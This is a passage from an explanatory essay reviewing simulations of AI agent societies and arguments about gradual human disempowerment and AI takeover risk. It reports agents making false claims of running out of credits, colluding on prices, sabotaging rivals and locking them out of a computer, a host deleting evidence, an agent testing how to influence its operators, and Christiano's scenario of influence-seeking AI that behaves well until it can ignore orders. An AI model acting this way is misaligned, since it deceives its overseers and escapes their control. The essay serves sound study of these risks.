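About three of the ten agents therefore cast no vote on a typical proposal, and we don't know whether they agreed, didn't care or arrived too late. Copies of one model don't always agree, since the ten agents in the Gemini town were also copies of one model and regularly voted against one another's proposals.

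The Claude town was the most peaceful, but it also had the most confirmed false claims by agents about running out of credits. Akkil and colleagues confirmed 18 claims there in which an agent said it had no credits left and would soon shut down, when the town's accounts showed that it still had some, although an agent often sent the same claim to several neighbours.

Hyland-Wood and colleagues studied the published logs of the Grok town and concluded that its agents appeared to have died from lack of energy, sometimes while they still had credits they could have used to recharge. Violence could look like the cause, because on the first evening one agent punched another, the victim hit back, and within 90 minutes a third was stealing credits. But a punch couldn't kill anyone. Agents died only if they ran out of energy or the others voted to remove them. The GPT-5-mini agents also neglected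 their survival, but committed almost no crime.

### How agents behaved in mixed company

The mixed town had three Gemini agents, three Grok agents, two Claude agents and two GPT-5-mini agents. Two of the Gemini agents, Flora and Mira, committed 216 of the 237 crimes in the breakdown. Flora repeatedly set fire to buildings, including the home of Kade, a Claude agent. On the tenth day, Kade threatened Flora once and stole from it twice. These were Kade's only offences among its 4,122 actions in the mixed town, and it had committed no crimes in the Claude town.

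Akkil and colleagues call this normative drift, meaning that an agent's conduct depends partly on the norms of the agents around it. The largest change was an improvement. Crimes made up 4.6% of the Grok agents' actions in their own town but only 0.4% in the mixed town. Better-behaved neighbours may have restrained them, but the two figures cover different sets of characters. Grok played all ten characters in its own town and only three in the mixed town. Those three did not include Anchor, a "conflict mediator" whose profile calls for physical confrontations.

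Crime in the mixed town also levelled off after about eleven days, by which time seven of the agents had died. The deaths are a simpler explanation than the paper's suggestion that the agents might have developed some restraint.

### What happened when someone enforced the rules

Hyland-Wood and colleagues rebuilt the town from the published material to see whether enforcement would help. They ran it 79 times, using only Grok agents because the Grok town had been so violent. Their version had 39 tools, and each run lasted two or three simulated days.

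Software that blocked every attempted crime kept crime at zero, but punishing agents afterwards worked much less well. In one study, agents could report a crime from anywhere in town. When conviction depended on witness reports, with odds of proof taken from Australian crime statistics, 42% of reports led to a conviction. With a signed record of every action, 92% did. Over five runs, agents committed 154 crimes with witness reports and 118 with the signed record. But a punished agent typically committed another crime within an hour of simulated time.

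One reason is that crime still paid. An act of intimidation earned the offender 80 points of influence, and a proven report cost it 210 points, but the other agents reported only about a third of crimes. Even if every report led to a conviction, the expected cost was

0.33 × 210 ≈ 69,

which is less than 80. The other reason was Anchor, which committed 86% of the crimes and received 54 of the 57 punishments. Its profile told it to create conflict, and in its reasoning it treated a report against it as more conflict rather than as a cost. Offenders also attacked agents that had reported them.

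In the final study, the researchers divided the agents among three organisations and let one of them host the system that blocked crimes, kept the log and judged complaints. In some runs, the host let its own agents commit crimes, deleted the evidence and accused innocent agents from the other organisations. Over five runs, its agents committed 71 crimes. The host upheld none of the 42 complaints about them and all 55 of its own false accusations.

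The other two organisations' agents complained more on the second day than on the first, but they attempted no more attacks on the host's agents than they did under an honest host. Nobody proposed removing any of the host's agents, although the rules allowed it.

The agents had little chance to recognise a corrupt government, because their instructions told them that the record would prove any reported crime, and each run lasted only two simulated days. Their behaviour is therefore weak evidence that AI agents would accept such a government. When each organisation could check a shared record for itself, the cheating failed in every run. The researchers had an interest in that result, since they had designed the technology behind the record, but they registered their plans in advance and published every run.

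### Rank without police or courts

Agents can also form a hierarchy when none of them has the power to punish. In *Emergent Relational Order in LLM Agent Societies*, Ji, Chen and colleagues (2026) simulated a village of 18 agents for 30 rounds. Two clans had six members each, and the other six agents had no family. In each round the agents discussed who should produce which goods, each decided for itself what to do, and each community then shared out what it had produced. An agent had authority to the extent that others adopted its proposals.

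Authority became unequal and stayed that way. Agents that made more proposals had more authority, but talking more or earning more made no clear difference. When every agent had the same skills, only 6.9% of proposals went from one clan to the other, and agents with strong social ties gained authority mainly if they belonged to a clan. The advantage of belonging to a clan disappeared when the clans had different skills and needed each other's work.

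The village had ranks but no domination, because any agent could ignore any proposal. The researchers had also built in some of the conditions for this order. They assigned the clans and made each agent work through separate steps for emotion, moral judgement and group identity, based on theories from sociology. Without these steps, average authority fell by 70% with two of the three language models tested and by 39% with the third.

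In 2024, Dai and colleagues studied how a society acquires a ruler. They based their simulation on Thomas Hobbes's theory that people would escape a war of all against all by agreeing to obey a sovereign. Ji and colleagues list it among the studies in which language models reproduced a social contract. A sovereign whom everyone obeys out of fear could easily become oppressive. But a simulation built around Hobbes's theory is weak evidence that agents would choose a sovereign outside that setting, especially since language models have probably learned the theory in training.

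### Shared resources, shared habits and the use of force

In shared-resource games, agents use a common resource, such as a fishery, that collapses if they take too much. Hyland-Wood and colleagues report that GovSim, a 2024 experiment, tested 15 models in three such scenarios, and 43 of the 45 combinations of model and scenario ended in collapse. Leadership may help, since *PAVE* (2026) describes a later version in which groups that elected a leader and voted on policies lasted longer and did better than groups without leaders.

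The same review describes an experiment that let agents choose between a group that punished free-riders and one that did not. GPT-4o agents joined the group with punishment and cooperated. Models trained to reason at length chose the group without punishment and exploited it.

These games mostly treat the agents as equals. In *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026), four agents shared a resource for twelve rounds, but turn order or rights to take from the resource gave some more power than others. Cooperation was fragile, and models that cooperated as equals did not reliably do so when power was unequal. An agent's good behaviour among equals may therefore tell us little about how it would treat those with less power. However, the researchers assigned the power themselves, and the weaker agents could not communicate, punish anyone or form a coalition.

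In a 2025 experiment by Flint Ashery and colleagues, which Hyland-Wood and colleagues cite, populations of language models settled on common conventions without a leader or a vote. They also developed collective biases that no single agent showed. Such a bias could harm people even if no one intended it. For example, lending agents that copied one another might all come to avoid the same neighbourhood, although none would have done so alone.

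Agents can settle on a harmful practice with very little contact. In one experiment in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), three to eight agents competed as sellers, each trying to maximise its own profit. Nobody told them to form a cartel, but when they had a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Even without a channel, they matched one another's prices to the penny by watching the public listings.

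Another of Anthropic's experiments produced open conflict. Three agents using the same model each had to rewrite one program in a different programming language, and at first none of them knew the others existed. They assumed the others were obstructing them on purpose and responded with sabotage and malicious code. In many runs, one agent won by locking the others out of the computer. Hyland-Wood and colleagues mention one case in which the agents agreed to a performance contest and the losers stood down, but the winner had chosen measures that favoured itself.

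The outcome depended heavily on the model. Anthropic ran the experiment 120 times with each one. With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce, whereas most runs with Sonnet 4.6 either ended by force or never reached a settlement. Yet Sonnet 4.6 also ran the town without crime, and Mythos 5 also attacked a stranger's software in July. A model's behaviour in one simulated society is therefore a poor guide to its behaviour in a different situation.

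### How far to trust the results

Akkil and colleagues ran each town several times and say the broad pattern was the same each time, but they give figures for only one run per town. Those figures could have been quite different, since five runs of the rebuilt town with the same model and rules produced between 2 and 123 crimes. The gap between 0 crimes in the Claude town and 683 in the Gemini town probably reflects differences between the models, but chance could explain smaller gaps. Angelo's Fortune article, *Researchers let AI models run a simulated society. Claude was the safest* (2026), presented the results as something close to a ranking, but the researchers say they are not one.

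The models are also out of date. Emergence AI chose cheaper ones rather than each developer's best, and the Grok model is no longer available. Emergence AI has announced a second season with newer models on its *Emergence World* page, but developers have already released even stronger ones.

A more general problem is that researchers may build the result into the experiment. In *The PIMMUR Principles* (2026), a group of researchers audited 576 simulations with language models against six requirements:

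- **Profile:** agents differ from one another.
- **Interaction:** agents respond to one another rather than to a summary that the researchers wrote.
- **Memory:** agents keep and update what they have learned.
- **Minimal control:** instructions don't push agents towards the expected result.
- **Unawareness:** agents can't tell what the experiment is about.
- **Realism:** researchers compare the results with data about real people.

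Of these simulations, 91.1% failed at least one requirement, and only 2.4% met all six. Leading models correctly guessed the purpose of an experiment from its instructions 65% of the time. One earlier study of fake news had told its agents to favour information that fitted their existing beliefs. When the auditors removed that instruction, the share that believed the false story fell from 56% to 33%.

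The critique applies to studies that use AI agents to learn about human societies. If the question is how AI agents themselves behave, it doesn't matter that they differ from people. Leading instructions are still a problem, and Emergence World had several. Its agents read that they could gain influence by asserting "social dominance", including by punching, and then that violence was a crime. Under the starting constitution, agents who produced nothing would already lose their influence over resources. The profile of one agent, Flora, called for an economy that punished inaction, and in the Claude town Flora proposed the tax on inactive agents. The idea for that tax, one of the town's harshest laws, therefore came largely from the designers.

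These instructions can't explain why the towns turned out so differently, because all five had the same ones. But they make it hard to know how any of the towns would have developed without them.

The agents may also have been acting out stories. Language models have learned from many human accounts of feuds, elections and revolutions, and the description of the arson tool invited an agent to use it if its character was "driven to destruction, revenge, or chaos". Hyland-Wood and colleagues treat the crimes in their own town as moves in a game rather than failures of the model. That is reasonable for a simulated punch, but an agent might also mistake a real situation for a game. Mythos 5 may have thought it was in an exercise when it targeted real people.

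Emergence AI had a commercial interest in the subject. According to Verdict, the company builds agents and coordination software for businesses. It concluded from the experiment that such agents need formally verified safety systems. It also published its prompts and logs, which allowed other researchers to rebuild the town and question the causes of death.

### Disorder, conformity and oppression

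The agents did not create an oppressive order on their own in any of these experiments. The Grok and Gemini towns were violent, but no agent or group controlled the rest. The Claude town had many laws and almost no opposition. In a human society that could be a sign of fear, but these agents may simply have agreed. All ten survived and none used violence, although Akkil and colleagues did not systematically measure threats or blackmail.

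In these towns, a 70% majority could vote to remove an agent, which amounted to a death sentence. A faction of seven could have used this power to rule the other three. In the one removal that Emergence AI describes, the agent Mira cast the deciding vote against itself and wrote in its diary that this was the only act left to it that "preserves coherence".

The town with the cheating host came much closer to oppression. One organisation's agents could attack others without punishment, and the host had innocent agents convicted. But the researchers had written the cheating into the software, so the case can show how agents respond to such an order but not whether they would create one. In the fight over the shared program, agents did take power from others without anyone telling them to, but they gained control of only one computer, for at most four hours.

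Only AI agents lived in these towns, so they had no opportunity to dominate people, take away their livelihoods or remove their say over the future. The only people they could try to influence were the operators. According to Emergence AI, Mira began to treat the operators as experimental subjects and tested whether its posts on the town billboard could influence what they believed. Even if the posts worked, the operators could still switch off the town, and Mira controlled nothing they needed.

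## How AI-run institutions could turn against people without anyone intending it

Nobody depended on the simulated towns, so their operators could switch them off. Billions of people depend on real economies and governments, and AI systems are taking over more of the work that keeps these running. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit and colleagues argue that humanity could lose its influence over the future this way even if no AI system tried to gain power. People would hand over one job at a time, usually for a good reason, until institutions could run without them.

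### Why institutions serve people at all

The argument consists of six claims:

1. Economies, governments and cultures mostly produce what people want, but nothing guarantees that they will.
2. People keep them that way partly by deliberate choices, such as voting and shopping, and partly because these institutions can't run without human work and thought.
3. If institutions need less human work and thought, people lose some of both kinds of influence.
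4. Markets and governments already reward some harmful behaviour, and AI systems may pursue those rewards more effectively than people do.
5. Failure in one institution spreads to others, as when a rich industry pays for political influence.
6. If enough institutions drift away from human interests together, people could become unable to command resources or affect what happens, and eventually unable to feed themselves.

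The second claim is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen an economy that could do without people. A mine owner might pay for her miners' clinic out of kindness or because sick miners dig less coal, and an outsider can't easily tell which. If machines start digging the coal, kindness is her only remaining reason to keep the clinic open.

The first claim is modest, since Kulveit and colleagues don't say that present institutions are just or satisfy everyone. 80,000 Hours defends the claim in its profile of the problem by pointing out that the human population has grown and people have become richer and longer-lived, despite wars and pollution.

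### An economy that needs fewer people

Consumer spending makes up about 70% of the US economy, and for over a century about 60% of national income has gone to labour. People are therefore both the main producers and the main customers. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks such as weaving or arithmetic, and workers moved on to more complex ones. AI may be able to do those too. If it does, people lose their wages and, unless someone redistributes income on a huge scale, most of their spending power.

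Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to push firms to replace workers with AI. A firm can copy a trained AI system cheaply, whereas a human expert takes years to train. Employers must also obey minimum wage and safety laws for people but face few such rules for software. If students and companies expect machines to have a skill soon, they stop investing in it, which can speed up the replacement by leaving fewer skilled people to compete with the machines.

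AI had not begun to replace people on a large scale, according to studies from 2025 cited in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026). The paper reports that the computing power that goes into leading AI models doubles every six months, but that the economic effects have been disappointing outside narrow uses such as coding and telemarketing. AI has improved a great deal since those studies, so they are weak evidence about whether it will replace people on a large scale.

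The effect on wages is less obvious than it looks. *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) estimates that in all twelve industrialised economies it examined, labour's share of income is above the level at which wages would be highest. A technology that reduced labour's share would then raise wages. A standard textbook model shows how this can happen. Let s be labour's share of income and k the amount of capital per worker. Output per worker is k^(1 − s), and the wage is

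w = s × k^(1 − s).

A smaller s gives workers a smaller slice of a larger total. If k is 12, the results are:

| Labour's share | Output per worker | Wage |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2.70 | 1.62 |
| 40% | 4.44 | 1.78 |
| 10% | 9.36 | 0.94 |

Wages rise by about 10% at first. By the time labour's share of income has fallen to 10%, they are 42% below where they started, although the economy has more than tripled in size. Kulveit and colleagues include a similar, simplified forecast in which wages grow for a while and then collapse before machines can do every task. Good wages over the next few years would therefore fit their argument and a sceptic's equally well.

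The resulting disempowerment could be mild or severe. In the mild form, relative disempowerment, people live well on investments or state payments, but less and less of the economy responds to what they want. This would disenfranchise them if it spread to most important decisions. In the severe form, absolute disempowerment, AI-run businesses would incapacitate people by outbidding them for land, energy and raw materials. Food and housing might become unaffordable even while entertainment cost almost nothing.

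### Ideas that no longer need human followers

Kulveit and colleagues treat culture as a competition between ideas, habits and stories that people pass on. Harmful ideas often spread, but so far they have needed surviving followers to pass them on. A sect that forbade farming would starve, and its teaching would disappear with it. If AI systems wrote, recommended and repeated most of what people read, a destructive idea could keep spreading after it had ruined its human followers.

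There was a small precedent in 2023, when Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes adopted a moody and manipulative character called Sydney. Users posted their conversations with it, newspapers wrote about it, and these texts became training material for later models. A few lines of prompting could then produce the same character in other companies' models. Sydney did little harm, but it lasted partly because models could reproduce it so easily.

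People could lose influence over culture even while their own creative work flourished. Kulveit and colleagues compare this with Indigenous cultures in North America, whose artists have better tools and larger audiences than before but whose traditions remain marginal in their countries.

*Memetic Capture* (2026) argues that the process starts in culture, because people get the values they use to govern the economy and the state from it. It cites social media algorithms as proof that this is already happening. These algorithms show that software can influence what people read and discuss, but they don't show that culture has to fail first.

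*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of disempowerment in people's real use of language models, suggests that the drift might begin when people compete with others who use AI assistants, which will probably happen before they have to compete with independent AI agents. For example, reporters with assistants might write faster than reporters without them, but express values in their articles that they would not have chosen alone. If the faster newspapers outcompete the others, those values will spread through the news even though a human still signs every article. The study argues that effects seen in individual chats could extend to a whole economy, but nobody has yet measured this.

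### What it costs a state to ignore its people

States have needed their citizens as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. The sociologist Charles Tilly argued that this need helped make governments more responsive, and Kulveit and colleagues build on his argument. Even autocracies had reasons to educate their people, and in South Korea and Taiwan that education helped bring about democracy within two generations. Rentier states, which rely largely on income such as oil revenue, depend less on their citizens and can buy the loyalty of the army and the elite. A state that relied on taxes from AI companies might come to resemble a rentier state.

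Imagine a government that collects £100 billion a year. At first 70% of this comes from taxes on people's work. Thirty years later only 10% does, and AI-run companies pay the rest. Let R be total revenue, h the share from human work, a the fraction of that work that stops in a protest, and t the fraction of a year for which it stops. The government loses

L = R × h × a × t.

Half of all workers strike for three months to demand £3 billion for clinics. In a separate crisis, the government loses an election but stays in office, which saves it the £5 billion that the winners had promised to spend. People emigrate, work less and hide their income, so a fifth of taxable work disappears for a year.

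| | 70% of revenue from human work | 10% of revenue from human work |
|---|---|---|
| Loss if it ignores the strike | £8.75 billion | £1.25 billion |
| Cost of meeting the demand | £3 billion | £3 billion |
| Loss if it ignores the election | £14 billion | £2 billion |
| Saving if it ignores the election | £5 billion | £5 billion |

A government that cared only about money would give in to the strikers and respect the election in the first period, but would do neither in the second. It would stop respecting the election when h fell to 25%, and stop giving in to the strikers when h fell to 24%. Both changes could happen without any other event to alert people.

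Real governments also respect elections because officials believe in them and because police officers and soldiers might refuse to help a government that ignored them. AI could weaken the second reason by replacing the officers and soldiers. Revenue is also an imperfect measure of workers' power. If the strikers in the second period included electricians whose absence also stopped half of the AI-run economy, the government would lose £12.5 billion, more than it lost in the first period. A small group of essential workers might therefore protect everyone else for a long time.

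### Why the institutions might not correct one another

People normally use one institution to restrain another. Voters can tell the state to tax AI companies, and newspapers can expose corrupt ministers. But Kulveit and colleagues argue that influence between institutions can do harm as easily as good. The tobacco industry, for example, spent decades using its money to shape laws and attitudes.

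Fixing the problem in one area may also make it worse in another. Suppose the government in the example starts paying its citizens £40 billion a year to replace their lost wages. It can now threaten to withhold that income, while citizens can threaten to withhold only £10 billion in taxes. The payments solve an economic problem, but they make people more dependent on the state at a time when it relies on them less. Similarly, a government with the power to protect people from harmful AI-made culture would also have more power over what voters believe.

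Lost skills could make the change hard to reverse. In *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026), Sahoo describes governments that treat slow human deliberation as a drawback and delegate more decisions to AI. People then lose the ability to make those decisions themselves, and with it the ability to resist. Their position is similar to that of the power grid owners who had replaced every engineer able to run the grid by hand.

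### A totalitarian system without a dictator

Kulveit and colleagues write that citizens might end up living in "a novel form of totalitarian system". AI systems would draft laws that suited other machines, and people would need an AI system to tell them what they were allowed to do. Agencies would leave humans out of decisions because involving them caused errors and delays. Security systems would stop protests before they began. The state would work to preserve itself and treat its citizens as a risk to manage.

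This kind of social order would need neither leaders nor believers, unlike the totalitarian governments of the twentieth century, and it might not even be cruel. Kulveit and colleagues compare people in an AI-run economy to cattle on an industrial farm, which live in a system that feeds and houses them but that they can't understand or influence.

The argument for this stage is weaker than for the earlier ones. A government that no longer needs its citizens has less reason to serve them, but that alone doesn't give it a reason to oppress them. Kulveit and colleagues suggest it might see people as a threat or an inconvenience. An indifferent government could also leave them alone, especially if looking after them took only a tiny part of its budget.

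Sienicki and Sienicki also distinguish how much influence people have at a given time from the probability that they will lose it for good. A country that let AI systems run nearly everything could still be fairly safe from permanent loss if it kept trained human officials and practised taking back control. A country with livelier elections could be at greater risk if no one there still knew how to run the tax office.

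### Christiano's two stories

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano described a catastrophe without a sudden revolt before Kulveit and colleagues did. His scenario in *What failure looks like* (2019) has two parts. In the first, AI can find ways to achieve anything that people can measure easily over short periods, such as fewer reported crimes or higher profits. It is harder to train AI to actually prevent crime or to help people decide what kind of society they want. As AI grows more powerful, the easily measured goals increasingly determine what happens.

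In one of Christiano's examples, police forces behave much like the benefits agency's AI agent. They hide their own failures and suppress complaints, which lowers the number of complaints and makes citizens feel safer. People notice such problems at first and choose better measures. Later the system becomes too complicated for them, so they have it repaired by AI systems that also pursue something easy to measure. People do get richer for a while, and there may be no moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong.

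In the second part, some AI systems seek influence for themselves. They do well in training because pleasing their developers helps them gain it. They behave well until some shock, such as a war or a cyberattack, leaves people too weak to recover if many systems fail at once. People could also lose control without bloodshed. A general might give an order that the automated army ignores, then find that every attempt to respond depends on systems that also ignore orders.

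The second part is closer to a seizure of power, because some of the systems seek influence. Only the first part describes harm that nobody intends, and it differs from the argument about human labour. Christiano's police force goes wrong because it pursues a bad measure, so a better measure would help. In the strike example, the government measures its revenue accurately but has less to lose. In a later talk, *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, Christiano said the most likely dangers involve a world in which very few people understand the most important areas of activity. That would make either kind of failure hard to correct.

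### Critch's walk to the restaurant

The AI researcher Andrew Critch moved the emphasis from AI systems to the processes they take part in. His 2021 essay, *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, calls a process robust and agent-agnostic if it tends to reach the same result whoever carries out each step. Critch compares such a process to a group of friends walking to a restaurant. If one stops to look in a shop window, the others keep walking and the straggler catches up. The group still arrives, even though different people lead at different times.

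His main example is the "production web", a scenario in which companies adopt software that manages staff better than managers do, and those that refuse fall behind. Mostly automated companies in mining, construction and energy begin to trade with one another, and within a few years they can operate without human input. They sell people cheap goods, so it is hard to prove in court that they have done harm. By the time people understand the danger, they depend on these companies too much to stop them. The companies eventually use up or destroy farmland, drinking water and oxygen, and humanity dies out.

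Critch tells the story several times with different details. Software replaces managers first in one version and engineers first in another. Banks either lose their business to digital currencies or automate themselves. Every version ends the same way because companies face the same pressure to produce more. If the story is right, shutting down one company or correcting one AI system would achieve little, since another would take its place.

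The story's weak point is what happens inside the companies. An AI chief executive that served its shareholders would surely warn them that they were about to run out of water. Critch could answer that the shareholders had told it to stop consulting them, because consultation was slow and rival companies had given it up. But in the story, the companies' real objectives are also opaque products of early training. The companies are therefore misaligned as well as under competitive pressure, so the story doesn't show that pressure alone would lead to this outcome.

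### Whether AI would have done it independently

This route requires capable AI systems but doesn't require anyone to seek control. Each system has to do its assigned task well, plan well enough to outperform human staff, and act through the accounts and machines its employer gives it. It doesn't need to choose its own goals or start work without instructions. Kulveit and colleagues say the process need not involve "any deliberate or even agentic action by AIs", because people and institutions following local incentives can drive it. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) likewise classifies a gradual loss of control as unintentional and caused by many agents.

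It may then seem odd to say AI created the order "on its own", because human managers bought the systems and human ministers relied on them. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, borrows the historian Alex Roland's metaphor that technology opens a door, but people decide whether to walk through it. On this view, human institutions produced the order, and AI removed their dependence on people, which had restrained them.

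We can say that many agents each contributed to the disaster, or that competition gradually excluded people. Critch thinks both explanations can be true, as chemistry and biology both describe a human body. The first explanation suggests building AI systems that strongly object to pushing people aside, and the second suggests reducing the competition.

The better description may also change over time. Suppose a hospital's directors buy an AI system to organise appointments, under a contract they can cancel. Thirty years later, the hospital's AI purchasing manager buys an AI auditing service from a company that no human runs, and nobody at the hospital reads the contract. No system has a goal of ruling, but AI systems now make the decisions that keep people out. "AI did it independently" is therefore a fairly good description of how such an order would continue, though a poor one of how it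 would begin. The order would still meet the test of having no human direction, since no person chose the harmful result.

### Owners and voters

Some critics doubt that all of humanity could lose power like this. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of notes from August 2025, points out that people own the companies and the machines. The income from AI systems' work goes to these owners unless the systems earn wages, which governments can tax. According to the notes, the leaders of a few powerful countries and AI companies would also have every reason to keep control, so it is hard to see how they could lose it. On this view, a small number of people would likely end up with extreme power.

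Ownership may protect even these people less than it seems. Kulveit and colleagues mention the English landed aristocracy, which held most of the wealth at the start of the industrial revolution but still lost power to new entrepreneurs. Christiano imagines investors whose AI advisers persuade them that their money is changing the world when it isn't. These are reasons why owners might fail, but they don't show that all owners would.

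Even if the objection is right and a few hundred owners remain powerful, a population with no wages and no influence would still live under a destructive order. According to the notes, this kind of human oligarchy could arise without anyone planning it, if the elite let markets and culture take their course.

Voters might use the state to prevent this. *How to Count AIs* (2026) predicts that politics will protect people against many kinds of disempowerment, because they will still be able to vote, choose representatives and regulate AI. Veitch calls it "simply delusional" to expect democracies to control the power of AI, since they have long coexisted with great inequalities of wealth and influence. That is too sweeping, because democracies have also taxed the rich and broken up monopolies. The strike example suggests a narrower worry, that people may keep the right to vote after the government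 has lost much of its reason to respect the result. Voters would therefore do better to act early. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) argues on these grounds that governments should pass a tax on AI use before they lose the incentive to do so.

### Honest assistants and rival companies

A slow process gives people time to notice it, and AI could help them. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that if developers solve alignment, leaders will have truthful assistants that are smarter than any human adviser and can tell them what their decisions would lead to. But David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, argued in an interview recorded in August 2025 that people could lose control even if every AI did exactly what it was told.

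A warning may not be enough if any institution that acts on it alone would earn less. Suppose two banks each earn £10 million a year when their human directors review every major decision. If one bank drops the reviews, it earns £12 million and its slower rival earns £4 million. If both drop them, costly mistakes leave each with £6 million. A truthful assistant would tell both boards that they should keep the reviews, but it would also have to tell each board that dropping them pays more this year, whatever the other bank does.

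The banks can escape this trap if they expect to compete for many years. Let d be the weight a bank gives to next year's profit compared with this year's, and suppose that if either bank cheats, both drop their reviews from then on. Keeping the agreement pays if

10/(1 − d) ≥ 12 + 6d/(1 − d), or d ≥ 1/3.

Most businesses care about the future more than that. But each bank must be able to see whether the other is cheating, and must survive the year in which it finds out. This is easier for two banks than for thousands of companies in rival countries. In the notes, the critic is hopeful partly because only a few countries and companies lead in AI, and partly because AI could help them reach agreements and check on one another.

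Leaders might also stop asking whether relying on AI is dangerous. In a scenario from 80,000 Hours, the first companies and politicians to rely on AI become more successful. Later, a board overrules its AI system and the company's share price collapses because the system's strategy was better. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* offers a stronger version of the argument it criticises, in which people come to prefer assistants that play down the danger because the truth would reflect badly on how they live.

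A more technical objection in the same notes is that gradual disempowerment seems to require AI systems that are neither badly misaligned nor well aligned. Badly misaligned systems might seize power outright, and well-aligned ones would help people fix the problem. The middle state may not last, since millions of AI systems could be working on alignment while the process unfolded. But much depends on whom the systems are aligned with. If an AI system perfectly serves a tax office that has stopped serving the public, alignment researchers would find no fault in the system to correct.

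Handing over decisions isn't always bad. According to the notes, well-aligned AI might govern more wisely and less selfishly than people do, and 80,000 Hours accepts that some versions of "disempowerment" could look like a utopia. As with the quiet parliament, the test is whether people could still dismiss such a government, because otherwise they would depend entirely on it continuing to govern well.

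### Pensioners, Norway and the Luddites

Rich countries support millions of people who don't work, including children, pensioners and people with severe disabilities. This shows that governments also help people who aren't useful to them. But pensioners used to work, most have relatives who still do, and working people expect to grow old. A country where nobody worked would lack these ties between the people who pay for support and the people who receive it.

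Norway is a better counterexample. It has great oil wealth, yet *Resolving the automation paradox* notes that it remains a democracy and invests its oil profits in a fund that plausibly benefits most of its citizens. So income that doesn't come from labour need not corrupt a state. But Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil, and it still needs its workers. Its example is most encouraging for countries that build strong institutions before AI wealth arrives.

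People may also resist. Jedlička complains that accounts of gradual disempowerment include the forces that worsen it but leave out those that would slow it. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. In 2023, striking Hollywood writers demanded rules on the use of AI. Many of the workers whose jobs AI threatens are skilled professionals, who may be better at organising than the machine-breakers were.

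Jedlička admits that the machine-breakers' effect was often short-lived. He also expects AI to create an "AI-loyalist" bloc of supporters whose jobs and investments depend on it. Protest would work best while the economy still needed the protesters, but wages might be rising then, and the danger would be hardest to see.

Countries would probably not all follow the same path. Jedlička thinks the European Union's tradition of protecting workers could soften the shock there, while China's government could control the spread of AI more tightly. People would then still run things in some countries, and the rest of the world could see that alternative. But Kulveit and colleagues fear that countries that keep people in charge will fall behind, and that the strongest economies will be those where people have the least power. How long a cautious country could hold out would depend on how much growth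 it gave up and whether its faster-growing neighbours left it alone.

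## How likely researchers think it is and where they disagree

Estimates of the danger from AI range from almost zero to near certainty, partly because they measure different things. Some cover the next three years and others several thousand. The best-known estimates also leave out some kinds of destructive social order, so they don't directly show how likely AI systems are to create one on their own.

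### Carlsmith's six steps

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) divided the case for AI takeover risk into six steps and gave each a probability, assuming the earlier steps had happened. All six probabilities are for the period up to 2070. The argument concerns AI systems that outperform the best people at tasks that bring power, such as science, strategy or hacking. These systems also make and carry out plans, and they understand what they could gain from power over people.

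| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| 3. Systems that would seek power in unintended ways are much easier to build than safe ones, and still look attractive to use | 40% |
| 4. Some of them seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% |
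| 6. The result is an existential catastrophe, which destroys most of humanity's potential | 95% |

The total is

65% × 80% × 40% × 65% × 40% × 95% ≈ 5%.

By May 2022 Carlsmith had raised the estimate to more than 10%. The original estimate was very rough. It ranged from about 1% with optimistic figures for every step to about 40% with pessimistic ones, and Carlsmith's best guess moved between 1% and 10%, depending partly on mood.

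If one step becomes twice as likely and the rest stay the same, the total doubles.

| Change to the 2021 figures | Total |
|---|---|
| None | 5.1% |
| Step 1 is certain | 7.9% |
| Steps 1 and 2 are certain | 9.9% |
| Step 3 rises from 40% to 80% | 10.3% |
| Step 5 falls from 40% to 10% | 1.3% |

Mythos 5 and the agents that attacked Hugging Face could already plan and hack, so someone making the estimate today might treat the first two steps as settled, which would nearly double the overall estimate. The probabilities of the third and fifth steps have the most room to rise, but sceptics also focus most on these steps. Thorstad's doubts about severe misalignment, for example, are mainly reasons to lower the probabilities of steps 3 to 5.

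Carlsmith excluded both harm caused by people using AI and misalignment that doesn't involve power-seeking, so the estimate doesn't cover most of the slow drift of institutions.

### Why multiplying many steps can mislead

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, calls one version of this mistake the "Multiple Stage Fallacy". People are often reluctant to give any step a very high probability, so splitting an argument into more steps usually lowers the total estimate. Five steps at 80% each give 33%, while ten give 11%, even if both lists describe the same events.

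Carlsmith knew of this problem and tried a version with only three steps, with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%. Multiplied together, these again gave about 5%. This is weak reassurance, as Carlsmith admitted, because someone who has spent months thinking in six steps will probably choose three numbers that give a similar result.

A less obvious difficulty is that the steps depend on one another. Suppose we don't know whether alignment is hard or easy, and think each is equally likely. If it is hard, steps 3, 4 and 5 each have an 80% chance. If it is easy, each has a 10% chance. The average for each step is 45%, and someone who multiplies the averages gets

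45% × 45% × 45% ≈ 9%.

But the correct answer is

½ × (80%)³ + ½ × (10%)³ ≈ 26%.

If step 3 happens, we will probably have learned that alignment is hard, which makes steps 4 and 5 much more likely. Carlsmith's probabilities are supposed to take this into account, but people may find it hard to imagine vividly that the earlier steps have come true, and so adjust too little.

A catastrophe could also happen without all six steps, for example if someone built a dangerous system out of curiosity, with no strong incentive. Carlsmith would have added a percentage point or two for such cases.

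These criticisms mostly suggest that the total is too low, but a direct guess wouldn't necessarily be better, because a single number can hide how many separate things have to go wrong. Clare's estimate for a human-led regime rose about a hundredfold after feedback, which shows that neither the steps nor the numbers are stable.

### Four ways to survive

In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2026) suppose that humanity survives for the next few thousand years and describe four "survival stories" that could explain how. They aim to make it harder for critics to reject a long argument by pointing only to its weakest step.

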